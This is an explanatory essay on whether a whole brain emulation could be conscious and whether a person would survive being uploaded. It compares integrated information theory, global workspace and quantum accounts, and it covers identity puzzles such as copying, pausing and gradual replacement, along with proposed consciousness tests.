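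Many machines called neuromorphic would not qualify. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons on a million ordinary processor cores, each of which updates many neurons in turn. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, comes closer because it represents neurons with analogue circuits, but it still sends their spikes through shared digital links. On this theory, two machines could run the same emulation and behave identically while only one had experiences, so someone buying an upload would have to check how the machine was wired.

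### Objections to the theory

The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it to illness or injury become clumsy and slur their speech without reporting any loss of consciousness. Supporters of IIT explain this by saying that the cerebellum consists largely of separate circuits that don't form a whole. Workspace theorists can explain it too, because the cerebellum does not broadcast information across the brain.

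The theory also has consequences that many people find hard to believe. In 2014 Scott Aaronson showed that a large but simple network of logic gates could have a higher *Φ* than a human brain while doing nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi replied that even a plain grid of such gates could be conscious.

According to IIT, an unfolded chain like the one described earlier is not conscious at all, even though it gives the same output as the network with loops that it replaces. But Adrien Doerig and colleagues point out in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that a person whose brain worked like the chain would give the same answers in every experiment, so no experiment that relies on people's reports could show that loops matter. Marshall and colleagues would test IIT mainly in healthy adults, whom we know to be conscious, and then extend it to machines. This is a sensible way to choose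 between theories of the human brain, but it gives weaker support for a claim about computers, because all healthy adults have the same kind of hardware.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* questions why IIT's supporters analyse a computer in terms of its hardware elements, a choice that may come from an engineer's view of the machine. The units that best capture the computer's own organisation might each combine many pieces of hardware. If experience can also exist at more than one level of a machine, which IIT rules out, the transistors could score low while the emulated brain was still conscious at its own level.

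*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against IIT. If a patient's neurons were replaced one by one with small conventional computers that did the same job, his *Φ* might collapse while he went on describing the same vivid experiences. Supporters of IIT can accept this, but the patient would then be as wrong about his own mind as Chalmers's Joe.

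### The test against global workspace theory

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT and global workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

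| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main area | The back of the cortex | A network that includes the prefrontal cortex |
| Predicted timing | Activity lasts as long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears |
| Result in its favour | Some activity at the back of the cortex did last that long | The prefrontal cortex held information about the kind of picture |
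| Result against it | The predicted lasting synchrony between areas did not appear | The second burst was mostly missing, and some details of the picture were not detectable there |

Neither theory won. The experiment tested where and when the brain represents a picture, but nobody measured the participants' *Φ*. Calculating *Φ* in full is impossible for anything as large as a brain, because even 300 on-off units, one for each neuron of a worm, have about 10⁹⁰ possible states.

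A clear win for IIT would not have settled whether a computer could be conscious either. Someone could accept that human experience depends on lasting activity at the back of the cortex and still expect an emulation that reproduced this activity to be conscious. To test the theory's claim about computers, researchers would have to compare two systems with the same function but different physical wiring, but the two would give the same reports.

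### Quantum accounts

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, think that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes inside cells. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent system of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproven. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements, so their understanding does not come from following an algorithm.
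2. The physical process behind this understanding must therefore be one that no computer can reproduce. Penrose proposes a new kind of collapse of quantum states, caused by gravity.
3. In the brain, microtubules keep quantum states intact long enough for this collapse to happen in an organised way.

If they are right, a software emulation would lack both consciousness and some of the original brain's mathematical insight. A quantum computer would not help, because it can compute only what an ordinary computer can, though sometimes much faster.

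Few logicians accept the first step. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and mathematicians make mistakes and cannot prove that their own reasoning is consistent. Physics is also a problem, because Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires quantum states to last for about 25 milliseconds in a warm, wet brain. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that they would last around 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules, more than a hundred billion times too short. Hameroff and his colleagues replied with an estimate of 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still at least 250 times too short, though they suggested ways in which cells might protect the states for longer. In 2022, after looking for radiation from gravity-related collapse at an underground laboratory in Italy, physicists reported that the simplest versions of the proposal were highly implausible.

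Some results suggest that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues reported that rats first given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. But microtubules also carry materials around neurons, so the drug might delay unconsciousness without any quantum effect. The evidence for the quantum account is much weaker than the evidence that consciousness depends on patterns of activity among neurons.

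### Verdicts on three kinds of emulation

People who agree that today's machines are not conscious can still disagree about what an emulation would need to be conscious. Seth, Ned Block and Tononi signed a 2026 *Nature* article called *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, although Seth emphasises life and Tononi's theory would allow a conscious silicon brain. These views differ much more over the choice of hardware than over the addition of a simulated body. In the table, which includes functionalism for comparison, the emulation with a simulated body runs on a conventional computer.

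| View | Software emulation | Neuromorphic hardware | Emulation with a simulated body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functionalism | Conscious if it has the brain's causal organisation | Conscious on the same condition | Conscious on the same condition, and more likely to meet it if the body matters |
| Searle | Not conscious merely by running the program | Conscious only if it has the brain's causal powers, which he doesn't specify | Same as without the body |
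| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not conscious | Probably not, though a more brain-like machine is a better candidate | Probably not, because nothing is really alive |
| Jaeger | Not conscious | Not conscious with today's technology | Not conscious, because the machine does not make itself |
| Lerchner's abstraction argument | Not conscious because of its program | Possibly conscious because of its physical makeup | Same as without the body |
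| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience | Conscious if its physical wiring is integrated enough | Next to no experience |
| Penrose and Hameroff | Not conscious | Not conscious unless it reproduces the quantum collapse | Not conscious |

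## Whether a person's consciousness would carry over, and how to test for it

Even if the functionalists are right and a faithful emulation is conscious, a woman about to have her brain scanned would want to know whether she will wake up in the computer, or whether someone else will wake up there with her memories.

### Three views of survival

On the *biological view*, a person survives only as long as her brain or living body does. On the *psychological view*, she survives if someone in the future has the right mental connection to her, with memories of her life and a character that developed from hers. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person should care whether anyone will be connected to her in this way, but that it doesn't matter in itself whether that someone is strictly her.

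In ordinary life the three views nearly always agree, because a person's memories stay in her brain. Uploading separates them.

| View | She survives the scan | The scan destroys her brain | Chips replace her neurons one by one | The emulation pauses for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | She stays in her body, and the copy is someone else | She dies | She dies, though it is hard to say when | No difference, because the emulation was never her |
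| Psychological | Both continue her mind, so the view needs an extra rule to decide which is her | She survives | She survives | She survives |
| Parfit's | Both have the connection that matters | As good as survival | As good as survival | As good as survival |

Philosophers disagree about which view is right. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. In a later survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, the figures were 35% for survival and 40% for death. Neither question mentioned uploading, but Walker argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than such transfers between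 bodies do.

### When the original survives the scan

Chalmers bases his argument for pessimism on a non-destructive upload. Dave goes home after his scan, and a conscious copy of him starts running on a computer. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave.

1. If BioDave is still alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original brain either.
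3. So Dave does not survive a destructive upload.

The first premise fits how most people would treat the two, with BioDave keeping the house and the marriage. They can't both be Dave in the strict sense, because then they would be the same person, yet BioDave may be eating breakfast while DigiDave explores a virtual garden. The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is the same program whether or not BioDave survives, and it would be odd if BioDave's death in another room turned him into Dave.

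Closest-continuer theories accept this odd result because they hold that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Chalmers thinks optimists would do better to treat the case like one in which surgeons put each half of a brain into a different body. Dave would then survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, though he would not strictly be identical to either.

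This reply is little comfort to the person who stays behind. In one of Parfit's examples, a scanner sends a traveller's replica to Mars but damages the traveller's heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit thinks this is about as good for the traveller as ordinary survival, since he loses only a few days of memories, but few people in his position would feel that way.

Neither the upload's opinion nor the original's settles whether Dave's consciousness carried over. DigiDave, the upload, would remember agreeing to the scan and would be sure that it had worked, while BioDave, the original, would be just as sure that it had failed. BioDave knows only that he is still in his body, which doesn't rule out that Dave has also continued in the computer. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* discusses the common assumption that BioDave's verdict should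 override DigiDave's.

### When the scan destroys the original

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) defends destructive uploading as a cure for death. He distinguishes a person's "memory self", which includes everything she has learned, from her "point-of-view self", which is what she is experiencing now. They correspond roughly to the slow and fast state of her brain. He argues that only the memory self is unique to her because, for example, two happy people have more similar experiences than one person does when happy and when sad.

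Hayworth thinks the feeling that our whole past is present at every moment is an illusion. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke that destroyed his ability to understand speech, and not notice until someone spoke to him. Clive Wearing, a musician who lost his memories of past events and can't form new ones, plays the piano normally but fills notebooks with claims that he has just become conscious for the first time. Hayworth concludes that our sense of continuity comes from being able to recall memories, so an upload with the same memories would have it too.

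He also describes a test in which a machine makes an exact duplicate of a man named John. Beforehand, John says it doesn't matter which of the two a researcher will prick with a pin. Afterwards, John A dreads being pricked and John B is relieved that he won't be. Hayworth calls these reactions illogical because the differences between the two men are trivial.

John A's fear is easier to defend than Hayworth suggests. In ten minutes, only John A will remember dreading the pin. His memory will differ slightly from John B's, and Hayworth treats memory as the basis of the self.

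People also seem to care about more than their memories. If doctors had told Wearing before his illness that he would lose his memories and then be in severe pain, he would surely have feared the pain as his own. Bernard Williams made a similar point in 1970. Hayworth could answer that evolution gave us this fear when nobody had more than one body to protect, but that would explain the fear without showing that it is mistaken.

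Hayworth himself says that science can't tell people which self to identify with. So someone who refuses uploading because they identify with their living brain hasn't made a factual error, even if the essay's title suggests they have.

### Replacing neurons gradually

Chalmers begins his argument for optimism by imagining that silicon circuits replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, working in the same way as the parts they replace. It is hard to believe that any one replacement kills him, and if none does, he is still there after 100 months. Someone could reply that he dies gradually, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be killing us too.

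The argument is strongest if Dave stays awake. Replacing one neuron would not interrupt his stream of consciousness, so the same stream would run from the first replacement to the last. Chalmers considers such continuity an extremely strong reason to say that a person has survived.

He then imagines speeding up the process. The devices would have to replace about 330 neurons a second to replace all 86 billion in 100 months, and 24 million a second to finish in an hour. If Dave survives both, it is hard to say why he would not survive a replacement that took a second, or no time at all. An instant replacement is a destructive upload, so this argument contradicts the BioDave argument.

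According to Chalmers, pessimists should reply that the intermediate stages matter. Most people say that a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is still the same ship, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual but not instant uploading by appealing to *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. During gradual replacement, a working brain's states keep causing its later states while its parts change. When a brain is scanned and copied, the influence passes through a scanner and a file, which are not parts of a working brain.

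Others think that a person would survive both instant and gradual uploading, or neither. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who wrote a chapter of Blackford and Broderick's *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), doubt that a person would survive instant destructive uploading, partly because ordinary objects follow an unbroken path through space, whereas an upload's mind would have to jump from a skull to a computer. They are also pessimistic about gradual uploading because they think it raises the same issues. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, also treat the two as equivalent, but argue that anyone who would accept the gradual method should accept the other too.

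The methods do differ in immanent causation, but it is less clear that survival depends on it. In one version of gradual uploading that Chalmers describes, radio transmitters move each neuron's work to an outside computer. Anyone who thinks a person would survive this process has to explain why a radio link can carry a person to a new place and a file can't.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but would hesitate before trying it.

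### A year on pause

If operators stop an emulation and restart it a year later, the emulated person will not notice the gap. If they saved both her fast and slow state, she will finish the sentence she had begun. If they saved only the slow state, she will wake as if from an anaesthetic and may have lost her memory of the last few minutes before the stop.

Hayworth points out that people already survive such gaps in brain activity when surgeons cool them and stop their blood flow. *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) also rejects the argument that scan-and-copy uploading must fail because it breaks the stream of consciousness. The surgical cases suggest that a gap in activity is harmless, but they don't suggest the same about a change of hardware, because the patient wakes with the same brain. A paused emulation exists only as stored numbers, and its operators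 may restart it on a different machine.

How long an emulation is paused probably doesn't matter. A processor that alternates between two emulations pauses each thousands of times a second. If those pauses do no harm, there is no obvious length at which a pause would become fatal.

A stored file could also be used to start the same person twice. Both copies would have an equal claim to be the original person, and neither would have her original body, so closest-continuer theories would provide no basis for picking one over the other.

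If operators delete a faulty emulation and restore last month's backup, they might have killed someone, or only erased a month of her memories. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of uploading, including Wiley, think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting one would be a death. Others, including Hayworth, put more weight on memories, and deleting a branch might be acceptable if its memories persist elsewhere. On Parfit's view the loss is a matter of degree, so deleting a branch that has run for ten years is far worse than deleting one that has run for an hour.

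### An emulation with no single original

These cases all start with one person's brain, but in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company sets many of her parameters to the volunteers' averages. At first her processing is barely coherent. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic. She thinks clearly only after another million years or so.

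Bradley and Saad use the story to ask how people should treat such a being. It also shows that an emulation can come from human brains without continuing anyone's life. If there were 5,000 volunteers with equal weight, each would supply 0.02% of an average. Averaging would also erase most of what was particular to them. Suppose that the smell of smoke frightens one volunteer and comforts another. If we write these associations as −1 and +1, their average is 0, and Emma has neither. (Real brains would be harder to average, because one person's synapses have no exact counterparts in another's.)

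None of the volunteers could reasonably expect to wake up as Emma. On the biological view, she isn't a continuation of any of them, and on the psychological view, she is a new person. Parfit might allow that each volunteer has a slight connection to her, but not enough to count as survival.

Real uploads might fall between Emma and a perfect copy. If a scan recorded a woman's wiring but not how easily each of her neurons spikes, engineers might fill the gaps with typical values from other people. On the psychological view, her survival would depend on how much of her memory and character was lost with the original values. There is probably no exact percentage at which she stops being herself, and Parfit's view fits this best because it doesn't require one.

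### What biostasis practitioners believe

In their 2025 survey of 22 people who work in biostasis, McKenzie and colleagues also asked what respondents thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself". They told respondents to imagine a full emulation done optimally, on neuromorphic hardware if necessary. Respondents who weren't interested in biostasis for themselves could answer as they thought someone who had signed up for it would.

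| Answer | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Mostly or fully expect revival and continuity of experience | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards expecting it | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards not expecting it | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully do not expect it | 4 (18%) |

So 73% at least leaned towards yes. McKenzie and colleagues found the 22 respondents through their own professional networks and the speakers at a biostasis conference. People who doubt that preserved patients can ever come back are unlikely to choose this work, and those who do it may have money or a career at stake. Even a random sample of 22 would leave a wide margin of error, and the true figure could easily lie anywhere from about 52% to 87%. In another survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

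The wording also makes the result hard to interpret. "Mostly or fully" groups confident people with less confident ones, and asking about a perfect emulation excludes most of the practical reasons for doubt. The survey shows that many practitioners would accept emulation as a way to survive, but it is little evidence that they are right.

One respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to find itself running on a computer. We could learn from their opinions what the originals had believed, but not whether either person had survived.

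### Why the emulation's own word proves little

Asking an emulation whether it is conscious raises the same problem. A faithful copy of a conscious woman will say "Of course I am", because she would have said so and the copy works through the same steps. If a faithful copy could lack experience, it would still give the same answer.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim, makes the problem precise:

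*new odds = old odds × P(report | conscious) / P(report | not conscious)*

*P(report | conscious)* is the probability that the copy would say it is conscious if it were. A faithful copy would be just as likely to say so if it were not conscious, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the report does not change the odds that the copy is conscious. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the emulation was conscious should still think so after a year of moving conversations with it.

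The emulation's report of its experience can still show whether the copy is accurate. If the emulation said that everything had gone dark, engineers should suspect a fault, because the original brain would not have produced those words in the same situation. Functionalists would count evidence that the copy is accurate as evidence that it is conscious, but the emulation's report gives no one else a reason to agree with them.

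Schneider and Edwin Turner designed their AI Consciousness Test for a machine that might merely be repeating what people say about consciousness. The machine's developers would limit what it learned about consciousness, then see whether it easily grasped ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies. An emulation of an adult could not take this test fairly, because the original person had already heard of these ideas. In any case, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) point out in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that a sceptic could explain a pass by the machine's mechanism alone.

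### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who are awake after a severe brain injury but can't speak or respond reliably. The *perturbational complexity index* measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review, explains that the method bypasses the senses and muscles, so the patient doesn't have to understand or do anything.

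*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation:

1. A coil against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for 300 milliseconds.
2. Software estimates which parts of the cortex responded to the pulse and when, and turns the result into a grid of ones and zeros.
3. A program compresses the grid, much as a computer compresses a file. The index is higher if the grid is harder to compress.

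The grid compresses easily if only one area responds, because most of it is zeros, or if every area responds in the same way, because the rows repeat. The score is high only when activity spreads and areas respond differently. *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* reports that a pulse sets off spreading activity in awake people, but only local activity in non-REM sleep, when people often have little or no experience.

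Researchers chose the cutoff by testing people whose state of consciousness they already knew. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes an independent check on 24 patients with severe brain injuries. Twelve were minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight but definite signs of awareness. Eleven of the twelve scored above the cutoff, a sensitivity of 92%, though one more miss would have reduced it to 83%.

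Of another 11 patients who were awake but showed no signs of awareness, seven scored low on the index and four scored high. The four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them, and they could not report whether they were conscious.

A faithful emulation would pass the test whether or not it felt anything, because the index depends only on the pattern of activity, which the emulation reproduces. Engineers could apply a simulated pulse, record the simulated activity and calculate the index in the usual way. If the original brain scored 0.45, an accurate copy would score about 0.45 too.

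Supporters of integrated information theory helped develop the index, but even they could not accept this result as proof, because their theory would require them to disturb the computer's chips rather than its simulated neurons. The cutoff would be useless for interpreting that test, because nobody has tested it on chips.

The index would still be useful to someone who accepted functionalism. A badly tuned emulation might be in something like a coma, and a low score could reveal this to its makers, who might otherwise assume it was silent because of a speech fault.

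### Schneider's chip test

In the chip test, which Schneider proposed in 2019, surgeons replace small parts of a person's brain with chips, one at a time. After each replacement, the person considers whether anything is missing from her experience. If something is, she says so and the surgeons stop. If she notices no loss by the end, Schneider would conclude that the chips can support consciousness.

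Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test relies on the kind of report it was meant to replace. Schneider doesn't trust a fully artificial brain's report that it is conscious, but she does trust the person's reports while chips are replacing parts of the brain. Suppose that one part of the brain produces the feeling of thirst and another part checks what the person is feeling. If a chip replaces the first part and sends the same signals, the checking part will find nothing wrong. The person will sincerely say that she is thirsty, whether or not the chip produces any feeling.

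This practical test has the same problem as the fading-experience thought experiment. Udell and Schwitzgebel conclude that it has an "audience problem" because people who think silicon can be conscious don't need the test, and most people who doubt this have no reason to trust its result.

The test could still detect bad chips. Schneider doesn't expect chips to match neurons in every small detail, so a chip might correctly handle the signals that control behaviour but disrupt something else. If people repeatedly reported that colours had vanished after a certain replacement, engineers would learn that the chip left out something the brain uses to notice colour. If people reported no changes, engineers still couldn't tell whether experience had survived.

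### Watanabe's hemisphere test

In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) proposes connecting a machine to a human brain and "seeing for ourselves" whether it is conscious. The idea comes from patients whose surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. Many researchers think each half of such a brain has its own stream of consciousness.

In Watanabe's test, a mechanical hemisphere replaces one of a person's hemispheres. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of what we see. If the person sees one complete scene, including the half the machine handles, Watanabe concludes that the machine has visual experience. His lab at the University of Tokyo proposes cutting the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres and inserting a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. The cut fibres would grow onto the sheet, which would read their signals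 and send signals back.

The test assumes that each hemisphere of a normal brain produces its own half of our visual experience, an assumption Watanabe stated in the abstract of a talk, OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020). If the living hemisphere could instead produce the whole scene from information the machine sent, the person would see everything even if the machine were not conscious.

Even if the assumption is true, the person's answer would prove little. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech, and it would describe a complete scene if a mechanical right hemisphere sent it exactly the signals that the living one used to send. The person taking the test could not rely on her own conviction either, although Watanabe could reply that the test is for her and not for onlookers. The neurons in her living hemisphere would do the same things whether or not the machine had experience,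 so she would be just as convinced in both cases. Some patients with damage to the right side of the brain lose awareness of the left side of the world without noticing, so a sincere belief that nothing is missing can be wrong.

The test therefore could not check integrated information theory's claim that hardware matters. The same hemisphere program would send the same signals whether it ran on a conventional computer or on neuromorphic hardware, so the person would describe the same scene.

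The test would be more informative for machines that are not exact copies. Watanabe's lab plans to train a network of spiking neurons to see, starting from measured brain connections. If a volunteer connected to it saw nothing on one side of their visual field, that would be evidence against the design, assuming the electrodes worked.

Watanabe also sees the method as a way to upload someone. As the Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes it, surgeons would separate a person's hemispheres and connect each to an empty artificial one. Her consciousness would spread into both artificial hemispheres, which engineers would then join into a complete digital mind. If the surgeons also reconnected her living hemispheres, her continuous stream of consciousness would lead to two people, as Dave's does.
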